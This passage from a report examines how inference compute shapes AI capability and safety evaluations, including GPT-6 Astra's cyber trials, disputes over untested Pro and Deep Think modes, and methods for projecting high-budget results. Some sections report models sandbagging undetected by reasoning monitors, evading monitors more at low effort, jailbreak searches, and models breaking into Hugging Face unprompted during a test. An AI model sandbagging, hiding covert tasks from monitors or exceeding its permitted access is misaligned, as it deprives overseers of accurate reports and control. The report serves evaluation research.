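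| Astra, 63% to 99.9% | Yes | No, cost fell | Yes | Direction only | Scaffold |
| Released o3, 53% to a possible 82% | Yes | No, 63 answers missing | Yes | No | Scoring rule |
| Astra's ten proofs | No | Not known | No | No | Undetermined |
| Aaronson–Ambainis proof | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Undetermined |

Compute also explains the gains in AISI's capture-the-flag experiments, which gave the same models larger budgets. Among the benchmark scores in the table, the largest jumps came from new models and scaffolds. The one clear gain from compute was 12 points, and it required 172 times as much compute.

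It would be a mistake to conclude that inference compute matters little. A new model can also make better use of a budget that would have been wasted on its predecessor. Take an invented pair of models:

| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 12% |
| New model | 20% | 60% |

A developer that changed both the model and the budget at launch would report a jump of 50 points. The new model alone adds 10 points and the larger budget alone adds two, so the other 38 depend on having both and can't be attributed to either alone. Measuring them requires running both models at both budgets, and most of the cases above lack at least one of the four results.

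### Why striking successes dominate the reports

Companies choose which problems to try and which results to announce. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that AI companies are searching the mathematical literature for open problems that their models can solve. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told the magazine that a reputation for difficulty can keep experts away from a problem, so some famously hard problems may have easy solutions. A company that searches widely will find the problems with easy solutions first.

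Rybin estimated that GPT-5.5 Pro solves minor open problems in a single attempt about 0.4% of the time. At that rate, a company that tried 1,000 problems would expect to solve four. Announcing those four solutions would impress people, and few readers would ask how many problems the company had tried.

Four successes on the first try don't show whether the model could solve the other problems with more attempts. If it can solve those four reliably and the rest never, more attempts will not help. If it has a 0.4% chance on every problem, 250 attempts at each would solve about 63% of them. Rybin thinks the truth is closer to the first case, but says researchers need more experiments to find out.

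Selection of successes is less obvious in benchmark reports. Each of OpenAI's launch scores for Astra is the highest the model got at any effort level. Suppose a model's true score is 60% at all six levels and chance typically moves each measured score by three points. The highest of the six will average nearly 64%, even though effort made no difference. Readers can only see this if they have all six scores, which ARC Prize published for Astra.

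Failed attempts are also harder to publish, because a failure may only mean that the researchers used a poor prompt or stopped too soon, while a correct proof needs no explanation of how they set up the run. There's also a commercial reason, as thezvi argues that OpenAI should have given the ten problems to Sol with a similar budget, but that this would have been more work for worse marketing.

Companies can avoid some of this by letting others choose the problems. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge with research-level problems from leading mathematicians, and shared the model's proof attempts. Because the list was fixed, readers know how many problems the model tried. To measure what inference compute contributed, OpenAI would also have to run the same model on the same problems with several smaller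 compute budgets and publish the failures.

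## How developers test models before release

Developers have to say in a system card which capability thresholds a model has not reached. This is hard to show because a model that fails a test at one compute budget may pass it at a larger one. How much a reader can conclude from a failure depends on whether the test was systematic or ad hoc. A systematic test has a fixed list of tasks and stated rules, and the best ones are run at several budgets. An ad hoc test might be a single trial in which experts watch a model attack a real program, or a run at one convenient setting. OpenAI used both kinds of test on GPT-6 Astra.

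### Automated cyber tests of Astra

OpenAI ran six automated cyber tests, which differ in how they treat inference compute:

| Test | Tasks | Inference compute | Astra's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | 869 known flaws | Output tokens, up to a cap | Above GPT-5.6 Sol's best of 30.3% |
| SRE-Bench | 262 compiled files | One and four attempts | 88.0% and 99.2% |
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws | Several effort levels, five attempts per flaw | 100%, even at the lowest level |
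| Newer internal version of ExploitBench | 20 recent flaws | Output tokens reported | 31.5% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 183 known flaws | Output tokens reported | 85.4% |
| Sandbox Bench | 22 targets | One score | 45.5% |

ExploitGym gives the most information about inference compute. The model receives a known flaw and must turn it into a working attack. The test has a token cap but no time limit, and OpenAI plots the success rate against the number of tokens the model wrote. Readers can compare models at equal token budgets and see whether their scores were still rising when the test ended.

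The results for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI added to the card on September 22, show why this is useful. GPT-6 Sol did better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at similar token counts, but its best score was 22.1%, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached 30.3% by writing many more tokens. The newer model would therefore have ranked higher in a test at one modest token budget but lower in a comparison of best scores. The lower best score also doesn't prove that GPT-6 Sol had reached its limit, because it may stop sooner at its highest effort setting. If so, a tester would have to make it continue to find out what it could do with as many tokens as its predecessor.

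ExploitGym can miss capabilities that need more tokens than its cap allows. It also gives no credit for partial progress, so a model could come close to solving many challenges without its curve rising. Because each challenge describes the flaw, the test doesn't measure how well a model finds flaws.

SRE-Bench measures the value of repeated attempts. Astra failed about 31 of the 262 tasks when given one attempt and two when given four. If all the tasks had been equally difficult, Astra would almost certainly have solved every one within four attempts, so those two are probably much harder for it than the rest. With only two tasks unsolved, the benchmark can't show what a hundred attempts would add. The attempts were also independent, so the result gives little information about a single attempt four times as long.

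ExploitBench was too easy to show any benefit from extra compute. OpenAI also suspects that Astra had memorized some of the flaws from its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded with a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built the newer version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. GPT-6 Sol's best success rate on it was 5.5%, and GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in the family, never succeeded.

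Sandbox Bench has the opposite problem, because most of its targets were out of reach for three of the models at the budget they had. Astra broke through on 10 of the 22 targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna each broke through on one. Those three scored 30.3%, 22.1% and 11.6% on ExploitGym, so they are not equally capable, but their identical Sandbox Bench results don't show which was closest to solving more.

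OpenAI describes all its capability results as lower bounds and says that longer runs or different scaffolds could reveal greater capabilities. The caveat is correct, but a lower bound is more useful for showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

### Trials supervised by experts

OpenAI's own security experts also tested Astra in a laboratory on two widely used pieces of software, a browser and the core of an operating system. Astra ran in Codex at the highest effort setting, with web access and up to 64 subagents, which are helpers that the main agent directs. The experts watched for safety problems and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research.

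Astra succeeded against the operating system within 12 hours. It first succeeded against the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours.

The browser took 29 hours, so a tester who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. OpenAI gives the time but not the number of tokens, and time can be a poor guide to token use when many agents work at once. If all 64 subagents were active throughout, they would have done 1,856 hours of work. If only ten were active on average and each wrote 50 tokens a second, they would have written about 52 million tokens, which would cost $2,600 at Astra's list price, excluding input tokens.

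One success was enough to show that Astra had the ability, so the trial didn't need a fixed list of tasks or repeated runs. A failure would have been much harder to interpret, because a capable model can easily fail one or two trials by chance. OpenAI mentions several long evaluations on real targets but describes only two, so readers can't work out a success rate. The browser result is slightly weaker evidence of full autonomy than an uninterrupted run would have been, because people noticed the missing protections and had Astra continue working.

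Irregular, the security firm that took part in AISI's budget experiments, tested Astra separately. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, whereas OpenAI's experts saw two. The targets may have differed in difficulty, or Irregular's runs may have been too short or used fewer agents. OpenAI's summary of Irregular's work doesn't give the budgets, so readers can't tell what caused the difference.

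Irregular's results show the effect of repeated attempts. On ten long attack scenarios, Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average but solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Irregular also estimated that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming equal prices per token.

This evidence is weakest for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which OpenAI judged to be below the Critical threshold. OpenAI cites its automated tests for them and reports no long trial with dozens of agents, though such a trial would have been most informative for models whose danger was in doubt. GPT-6 Sol's low score on the recent flaws makes it much less likely that a long trial would have succeeded. But its 5.5% average could come from occasional success on many flaws, in which case a persistent attacker would do far better.

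Outside testers may not have time for long trials. Apollo Research had three days in total to test Astra for deception and sabotage, and the browser trial alone would have taken more than half of that.

### Biology and AI research tests

OpenAI's biology tests have fixed questions and thresholds but barely vary the amount of inference-time compute. Four of them measure whether a model could help a novice create a known biological threat, which is OpenAI's High threshold. For each test, OpenAI compares one headline score for Astra with a threshold based on expert performance. The chart for one test, on troubleshooting virology experiments, has a note about estimated API costs, which suggests that the chart may cover several settings, but the text discusses only one result.

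In its results for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI uses parallel scaling on one of the four tests. It scores the test of hands-on laboratory knowledge by taking the most common of 32 answers, while the other three tests use a single attempt. OpenAI doesn't give a single-answer score alongside the 32-answer score, so readers can't see how much the extra answers helped.

Refusals also make the results harder to interpret. On the laboratory knowledge test, Astra scored 63%, or 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. More compute can't produce an answer that a model refuses to give, so if scores on such questions don't rise with compute, the cause might be safety training instead of a limit on knowledge. A model may also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a test of dangerous knowledge and avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than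 11% of the deliberate errors.

None of this affected the decision about the High threshold. After the adjustment for refusals, Astra passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI applied the High safeguards. Larger budgets could matter more for the Critical threshold, which concerns help for experts designing new threats. OpenAI uses four prediction tasks as harmless stand-ins for that ability:

| Prediction task | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
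|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of a virus used in gene therapy | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.534 |
| Effects of changes to a human protein | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 11.35 | 12.58 | 12.9 |

All three models fell short of OpenAI's thresholds on every task. Astra is far stronger than the other two at cybersecurity, but it scored highest on only one of these tasks. This suggests that general reasoning ability is not what limits the models, and that extra reasoning might not help much either. Running the same model on the same task with ten times the budget would test this, but OpenAI reports no such comparison. It calls the thresholds preliminary, and they are based partly on a survey of 14 experts.

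SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested whether models could generate workable protein designs within limits on time and compute. Two versions of Astra were the first models it had tested that could do so. Older models may have lacked the ability entirely, or they may have needed more time.

OpenAI sets explicit limits on time and computing power when it tests models on AI research. PostTrainBench Lite gives an agent one chip and five hours to improve a small language model, while the full version allows ten hours. Halving the time makes the test cheaper but weakens any conclusion that a model can't do the work. OpenAI judged Astra to be below the High threshold in this field.

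Another test in the same group, MLE-Bench Revised, makes unusual use of inference compute. OpenAI first runs a scaffold that uses extra compute to produce a set of strong solutions to each of 72 machine learning problems, then ranks a model's ordinary solutions against that set. The ranking measures how ordinary runs compare with the high-compute solutions, but a safety team would also want to know how good the high-compute solutions are.

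### Tests of safeguards at several budgets

OpenAI varied the budget more thoroughly when it tested Astra's safeguards. In one test, an automated attacker tried to persuade the model to give harmful assistance over several turns, adjusting its approach each time. OpenAI plotted the share of cases in which the model resisted all n attempts, which is the defender's counterpart to pass@k. A model that resists 99% of independent attacks will resist 100 in a row only 37% of the time, so a high score against single attacks could be very misleading.

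OpenAI also put a lot of resources into searching for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's refusals. One part of the automated search used an estimated 200,000 hours of chip time, counting only the computation by the model under attack.

Small budgets can be risky as well. OpenAI found that monitors generally detect misbehaviour better when a model writes out more of its reasoning. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to carry out forbidden side tasks secretly, monitors that read only its reasoning caught it less often when it ran at low effort than at high effort. A safety team that tested only at the highest setting would have missed this. Monitors that could also see Astra's actions did much better, and in some of these tests caught it every time.

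### The dispute over OpenAI's Pro versions

A developer can also sell a higher compute budget as a separate product, and then has to decide whether to test it separately. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card describes GPT-5 Thinking Pro as GPT-5 Thinking with parallel compute. OpenAI decided that the safety results for GPT-5 Thinking were "strong proxies" for Pro's and did not repeat the tests. It made an exception for biology because GPT-5 Thinking was close to the High threshold and parallel compute can raise scores.

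Critics had already objected to a similar decision about o3-pro. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argued that developers publish "system" cards because the model isn't the only thing that matters. He accepted that OpenAI might have good reasons to skip a full assessment, but thought it should state them.

In March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro with a system card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. Mahajan and a co-author (2026), in *the current sota model was released without safety evals*, argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several kinds of dangerous work. They had discovered the problem while testing another model, when they accidentally spent $6,000 running biology questions on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. Pro did much better than they expected, and they could find no published safety results to compare with theirs.

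They later added a correction saying that Pro was probably the Thinking model with a scaffold, and that others had noticed the missing tests as far back as o3-pro. They thought it very unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because of OpenAI's other safeguards. But they still wanted small independent teams to test such versions soon after release, because outsiders would otherwise have an outdated picture of what the best systems could do.

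One reader of their post defended OpenAI's approach, arguing that if a model is safe in any scaffold that a malicious user might build, it is also safe in OpenAI's. Users can't copy Pro exactly, because OpenAI hides the model's full reasoning, but they can ask the ordinary model the same question many times and have a model choose the best answer.

This defence works only if the original tests included a compute budget like Pro's. Suppose a model is dangerous if it can solve 40% of a set of tasks, and it solves 30% in one attempt and 45% with parallel compute. If the developer tested only single attempts, it would have classified the ordinary model as safe, and a determined user could have passed the danger level before Pro existed by running that model in parallel. If the developer tested with parallel compute from the start, it would have applied stronger safeguards to both versions, and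 the release of Pro would have changed little.

OpenAI tests Pro separately only when results are near a threshold, a practice it largely kept for GPT-5.5. This is a reasonable way to save money, but OpenAI has to know how far parallel compute can move a score to decide what counts as near. In the example, ten points below the threshold was too close. On SRE-Bench, three extra attempts raised Astra's score by 11 points, and the rise would probably have been larger if the first attempt had scored lower.

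OpenAI did more testing in September 2026, when it turned Astra into a new product called "Dots", which are agents that run continuously and follow a time budget. It added an appendix to Astra's system card and repeated some of its alignment tests with different amounts of simulated time. These tests measure whether an agent behaves worse when it has longer to work, not whether it becomes more capable of a dangerous task. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also covers two modes of running the model, one of them with a single agent.

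### The dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think

Deep Think is a mode in which Google's Gemini models use more inference compute. In August 2025, Google published a separate card for the mode, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), but three months later Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) described Deep Think as an optional setting of Gemini 3 Pro. When Gemini 3 Pro launched, Google said in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that it was giving safety testers access to the new Deep Think before subscribers.

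Google upgraded Deep Think shortly before it released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reported scores of 48.4% on HLE without tools and 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize's second set of visual puzzles. Google published no safety results for the upgrade at the time. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, asked whether he had missed the system card, and argued that criticizing developers that disclose risks more than those that publish nothing would create a bad incentive.

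thezvi, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, records Google's answer, which it corrected after a first statement. Google did not think that its safety policy required new tests for the upgrade, but it had run some and would share them soon. thezvi was glad of the tests but considered both the delay and the claim that they were optional unacceptable.

Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that the critics were missing the real problem, which was that tests at the original model's release had ignored large inference budgets. Most safety policies date from around 2023, before developers could improve results much by adding inference compute. Brown argued that anyone willing to build a scaffold and pay for even more compute could already get abilities far beyond Deep Think's. He suggested testing what a model could do with a very good scaffold and, for example, $1,000 of inference. If developers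 did that routinely, a product like Deep Think would probably not change the risk much.

thezvi agreed that developers should test the original model with any scaffold that users could already build. But a better scaffold than users could build would need its own tests. Working out how to spend $1,000 effectively is also part of the cost of an attack, and a product that does it automatically removes that cost. This is a good objection. Brown's test would show the most that a skilled attacker could do, while the release of a convenient product increases the number of people who can do it.

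The upgrade later turned out to run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google had not yet released. Both had assumed that it was Gemini 3 Pro in a better scaffold. Brown's argument didn't fit this case, because even perfect tests of Gemini 3 Pro would not have covered a newer model.

The new underlying model raised the ARC-AGI-2 score more than Deep Think did. Google said that Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 77.1% was more than double Gemini 3 Pro's, so the new model added at least 38 points. Deep Think added another 7.5 points. Outsiders who knew only the final score could not have separated the two gains, which Google could have reported in a system card published with the upgrade.

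Google published its results later that month in the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2026). It tested the model mainly in Deep Think mode, so it based most of its threshold decisions on the higher-compute version. Earlier versions had crossed Google's cyber "alert threshold", a warning level below the one that requires stronger safeguards, so Google ran the cyber tests both with and without Deep Think. After accounting for inference costs, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it. Google saw no sign that Deep Think made the model more capable at cyber tasks, even at high levels of inference.

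Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* explains that its analysis of cyber risk focuses on whether a model could make serious attacks cheaper, which is a reason to adjust for cost. A mode that raises the cost of each success doesn't increase that risk. Cost alone would be a poor measure of the risk from attacks that nobody could carry out before at any price, but Google's other finding, on results at high levels of inference, covers that case.

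These results are reassuring about Deep Think and show that a mode with more compute isn't always more dangerous. But the card gives only a few sentences about them, with no token counts or cyber scores. Google compared two modes of one model, so the results don't show what would happen if an agent in the ordinary mode worked several times as long. AISI found large gains from letting agents work longer with other companies' models.

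Google DeepMind's latest report, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), is a separate document with sections on elicitation, outside testing and the possibility that a model underperforms on purpose. thezvi had criticised the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card for giving only quick summaries.

### Inference compute in safety policies

The decisions in these cards depend on how a company defines its capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists two conditions for the Critical cyber threshold, and a model needs to meet only one. The first is that the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human intervention. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Both conditions limit human help, but neither specifies how much inference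 compute the model may use.

Read literally, a threshold for what a model "can" do includes success at any price. Suppose a model breaks into a hardened system once in 1,000 runs, and each run costs $10,000. A success would cost about $10 million, which a government could afford but most criminals could not. Two careful evaluators could disagree about whether that model meets the threshold. When OpenAI analyzed threats from Astra, it considered well-funded attackers, smaller operations and repeated attempts, but it published no spending figures for them.

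A model reaches OpenAI's lower cyber threshold, High, by removing obstacles to carrying out cyber operations at scale, so the compute budget with the lowest cost per success matters most. For the Critical threshold, where one successful attack could be a disaster, testers instead need the largest budget that a serious attacker might use.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes "critical capability levels" at which "models or systems" may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. It sets each level at the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause that harm. The word "systems" could include a scaffold and many helper agents, but this definition also doesn't specify how much inference-time compute they may use. The April 2026 version has the same basic aim of identifying the levels at which models could pose severe risks.

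Google relies on a safety buffer between the alert threshold and the critical level. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. But a larger inference budget could use up some of the buffer even if Google develops no new model. If ten times the compute per task raised performance as much as six months of development, a user who ran today's model with that much compute could cross a six-month buffer immediately. Google also tests again when it detects a significant jump in ability, but it can detect this kind of jump only if it measures performance at large inference budgets.

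A rule that developers act when they cannot rule out a dangerous capability can partly make up for not testing at larger inference budgets. On August 7, 2026, after a few days of early results, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal uses of the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, and it confirmed the classification on September 1. The rule let OpenAI act before anyone had shown that Astra met the threshold, but the early results were already strong. A model that looked weak at ordinary budgets would not have caused the same concern, even if it could have succeeded with a much larger one.

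Brown has also proposed that safety policies account for realistic high-compute use. A policy could do this by setting a limit in tokens or dollars. A dollar limit would cover more compute each year as prices fall. A token limit would make results from different years easier to compare, but it would lag behind what attackers could afford.

Brown's example of $1,000 may already be too low for the most serious cases, because on the rough assumptions above, Astra's browser attack cost more than that before the final 12 hours. But with a budget of $1,000 per attempt, one attempt at each of ExploitGym's 869 challenges could cost $869,000, and ten attempts at each nearly $8.7 million. A developer following such a rule would therefore probably use the full budget only on the tasks closest to a threshold.

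## Estimating high-budget performance from cheaper tests

In slides from 2026, Brown puts the budget of a typical safety test below $100 and notes that a state could easily spend $10 million on inference. Running each task in a 100-task benchmark ten times would cost $100,000 at $100 per run and $10 billion at $10 million per run. No evaluator will pay $10 billion, so evaluators have to estimate the results of expensive runs from cheap ones.

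Some testers were also getting far less time with new models before release, just as compute costs were rising sharply, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Testing powerful agents carries risks as well. The week before the article appeared, OpenAI's models had, on their own initiative during a safety test, broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

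### Brown's and Cerruti's proposals

Brown wants evaluators to plot scores against compute or time, and safety tests to project performance at budgets beyond those tested. In practice, a developer would test a model at several budgets, publish the performance curve, extend it to the largest budget a serious attacker might use, and state how uncertain the extension is.

Like Villalobos and Atkinson, Brown sees expensive runs as a preview of later models. His slides suggest that a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. Epoch AI estimates a much slower fall, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, which would give developers more time to prepare.

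In *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* (2026), Cerruti argues that the projection should depend on what an attacker could afford. Attackers can try many versions of a prompt, use another model to improve them, and put more compute into the promising ones. Heavy spending is rational if the payoff is large enough. Cerruti therefore wants testers to estimate the risk at several levels of attacker effort and to state those levels in any claim that a model is safe.

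Suppose a successful break-in is worth $1 million to a criminal and each attempt costs $10,000. The attempts are profitable on average if more than 1% of them succeed. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, a tester who paid $200,000 for 20 attempts would see no successes 82% of the time.

Attackers can also spend money improving an agent before using it. *The "Bubble" of Risk*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), estimates that $36 of computing time could raise an agent's success rate on a set of hacking tasks by over 40% with fairly simple methods. A projection that only accounts for the agent using more tokens would miss this improvement.

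### Extending a performance curve

Suppose a model solves 20% of tasks with 1 million tokens per attempt and 30% with 10 million. A log-linear fit adds another 10 points for the next tenfold increase, which gives 40% at 100 million tokens. But the curve might instead level off, with each gain only a fifth of the one before, or follow a power law, in which every tenfold increase multiplies the score by 1.5:

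| Tokens per attempt | Levels off | Log-linear | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million (measured) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 million (measured) | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 100 million | 32% | 40% | 45% |
| 1 billion | 32% | 50% | 68% |
| 10 billion | 32% | 60% | 101% |

All three curves fit both measurements perfectly, so the two points give no reason to prefer any of them. The power law gives an impossible score at 10 billion tokens, so it would have to bend before then, but it could still hold at smaller budgets. METR (2026) describes log-linear curves and power laws as the two common patterns, and adds that there may be no consistent relationship.

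Runs at 100 million tokens would help distinguish the three curves. If runs are independent, the tester would need about 150 for the 8-point gap between the levelling curve and the log-linear curve to be twice the standard error, and nearly 400 for the 5-point gap between the log-linear curve and the power law.

Even if the tester has picked the right kind of curve, chance can throw off the projection. With 100 attempts at 1 million tokens and a separate 100 at 10 million, the 95% range for the log-linear projection at 100 million tokens runs from about 20% to 60%. The tester can narrow this range to 27% to 53% by making 100 attempts of 10 million tokens and counting how many had already succeeded by 1 million, because a lucky batch of runs then raises both scores together.

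This shortcut assumes that the start of a long run is like a short run. METR warns that it may not be, because an agent that expects to work for a week may choose a different strategy from one that expects to stop after a day. The size of this effect is unknown.

A tester can check a projection by leaving out the result from the largest token budget and trying to predict it from the others. If a curve fitted to runs of up to 10 million tokens gets the score at 50 million wrong, it can't be trusted to forecast the score at 10 billion. AISI is developing methods to forecast high-budget performance from lower-budget runs. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing.

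Jorgensen and colleagues learned more from runs with small token budgets by fitting a curve to each task. Such a fit treats a run that hits its limit as evidence that the task needs more tokens, which is weaker than evidence that the model can't do the task. Fits to 20 runs of at most 1 million tokens each could distinguish successive generations of models, while the full evaluation used 535 runs with 50 million tokens each. Telling two models apart is easier than predicting what either would score at 50 million tokens, and the researchers still expect evaluators to need larger budgets for long runs.

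### Forecasting rare behaviour

Developers also have to use a small set of test prompts to predict how a model will behave over a very large number of requests. A model that behaves well on 1,000 prompts before release may misbehave on one of the billions it receives afterwards. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast such misbehaviour from the test prompts, even when none of them has produced it.

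The researchers start by estimating each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds to it with the behaviour they are testing for. A query that has never produced the behaviour may still have a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. They can calculate the probability of one exact response directly, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible text. For a broader behaviour, such as giving any useful instructions for making a poison, they have to sample many responses and count how many show it.

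Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for large n it follows this pattern:

−ln Q(n) ≈ c × n^(−d)

Jones and colleagues fit the constants c and d to the ten highest probabilities in the test set, and then put in a larger n. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and the formula implies that it will shrink by another quarter with each tenfold increase in queries:

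| Number of queries | Exponent | Highest probability to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 1 in 49 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 1 in 18 |

The researchers tested the method on several of Anthropic's Claude models, using queries that asked how to make 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among as many as 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. Some very large misses raised the typical error to a factor of about 50. But because most of the probabilities were tiny, the forecasts were off by less than two percentage points on average.

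A simpler method, which assumed that all the transformed probabilities followed a bell curve, was typically off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. This difference matters because underestimates give developers false confidence. In a smaller and more realistic experiment with sampled responses, the extreme-value method was right three-quarters of the time in predicting whether at least one query would work more than half the time.

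Jones and colleagues made forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested, and think the method could go further. The method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries. That assumption fails if an attacker studies the model's refusals and rewrites the prompt after each one.

Success on a single hard task is harder to forecast than the effect of running more queries. With more queries, the model repeats the same small job, and the forecast concerns prompts that already work occasionally. In a long cyberattack, the prompt stays the same, but the extra tokens take the agent into situations that never arose in shorter runs, so those runs give the tester no probability to extrapolate. The tester also can't calculate the chance of a correct answer directly, because nobody has written out a successful 100-million-token attack, and many different attacks might work.

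### Predicting many attempts from a few

Success over repeated attempts at a task is easier to predict when each attempt starts afresh, because the chance of success per attempt stays the same. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is called pass@k. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, 2025) used about one to 100 attempts per problem to predict pass@k for k up to 1,000. They checked the predictions against records of 10,000 attempts at each problem.

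The usual method, fitting a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and k, gave poor predictions, often success rates above 100%. All the points used to fit the line come from the same attempts, so an unlucky sample shifts them together. The curve may also become straight only at values of k larger than the tester has reached. Kazdan and colleagues also found that an earlier method by Schaeffer and colleagues, a team that included Kazdan, consistently underestimated success at large k.

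Their replacement assumes that the chances of success on different problems follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two adjustable numbers, α and β. They choose the α and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely, and then average pass@k over the curve. When α is 1, the answer is simple:

pass@k = k ÷ (k + β)

If β is 99, the model solves 1% of problems on the first attempt, 9% within ten, 50% within 100 and 91% within 1,000.

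Because the hardest problems determine the curve at large k, Kazdan and colleagues also distribute their attempts unevenly, always giving the next one to a problem with the fewest successes so far. Their predictions were the most accurate on programming problems, mathematics and harmful requests. The uneven distribution helped a lot in some simulations, but they could not isolate its contribution on real data.

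The method's forecasts will be too high at large k if some tasks are impossible for the model, a bias that matters for safety tests. With a beta distribution, every problem has some chance of success, so the method predicts that the model will eventually solve everything. The researchers also could not check success rates below about 1 in 10,000, and they excluded agents that learn from earlier attempts, as a capable attacker would.

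Even a rough projection is better than ranking risks by a single attempt. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes jailbreaks whose ranking changes as the number of attempts grows. Suppose one jailbreak always works on 20% of harmful requests and never on the rest, while another has a 5% chance of working on any request each time it is tried. In a single attempt, the first succeeds four times as often. After 20 attempts per request, the first has still worked on only 20% of requests, while the second has worked on about 64%.

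### Where projections fail

All these methods are weakest on tasks that the model never solves in the low-budget runs. Suppose an agent usually needs between 2.5 million and 10 million tokens for a task, with a median of 5 million. If the number of tokens needed follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the agent succeeds about 1% of the time with 1 million tokens and 84% of the time with 10 million. There is about an 80% chance that twenty runs at 1 million tokens would all fail, which is the same result an impossible task would give. Finetuning the model on similar tasks might show earlier that it can do the task, but only if the tester has examples of how to do them.

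A projection also applies only to the scaffold that produced the data. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a study of agents on very long software jobs, found that token use could differ by an order of magnitude between scaffolds, so it treats each pairing of model and scaffold as the unit of measurement. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 36 points higher in a different scaffold than in ARC Prize's standard one, and extending its curve from the standard scaffold would not have predicted that gain.

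Performance can also depart from the measured trend at budgets larger than those tested. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which coding agents worked in sessions of up to 100 million tokens. At first they improved faster than a series of independent attempts would have, but they fell behind as the sessions grew. Extrapolating from the early results would have overestimated their later performance. In *SWE-Marathon*, the fifth of runs that used the most tokens for their task succeeded 8.3% of the time, compared with 11.3% for the fifth that used the fewest, and one agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row.

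According to MIRI's analysis, the largest budget that models can use well has grown over time, so an older model's plateau is little help in predicting where a new model will level off. Testers also cannot rely on the shape of a single run. An agent's best result so far stays flat until the agent finds something better, and a flat stretch looks the same whether or not an improvement is coming.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of forecasting on the progress curves of AI research agents in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*. For a single run, their forecasts were no better than assuming the score would stay at its latest value. When they combined several runs of each task, they could rank the tasks fairly well by how much improvement was still to come (rank correlation 0.72). A tester could use such a ranking to decide which tasks to run for longer, but not to predict how a run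 would end.

High-budget performance is hardest to estimate for an agent that works for months. Brown points out that the only sure way to learn what such an agent can do after a month is to run it for a month, and extra chips don't shorten the run if each step depends on the one before. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, and AISI published results for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on December 1. A three-month test that began on the day of Astra's release would have finished too late to inform decisions about either model.

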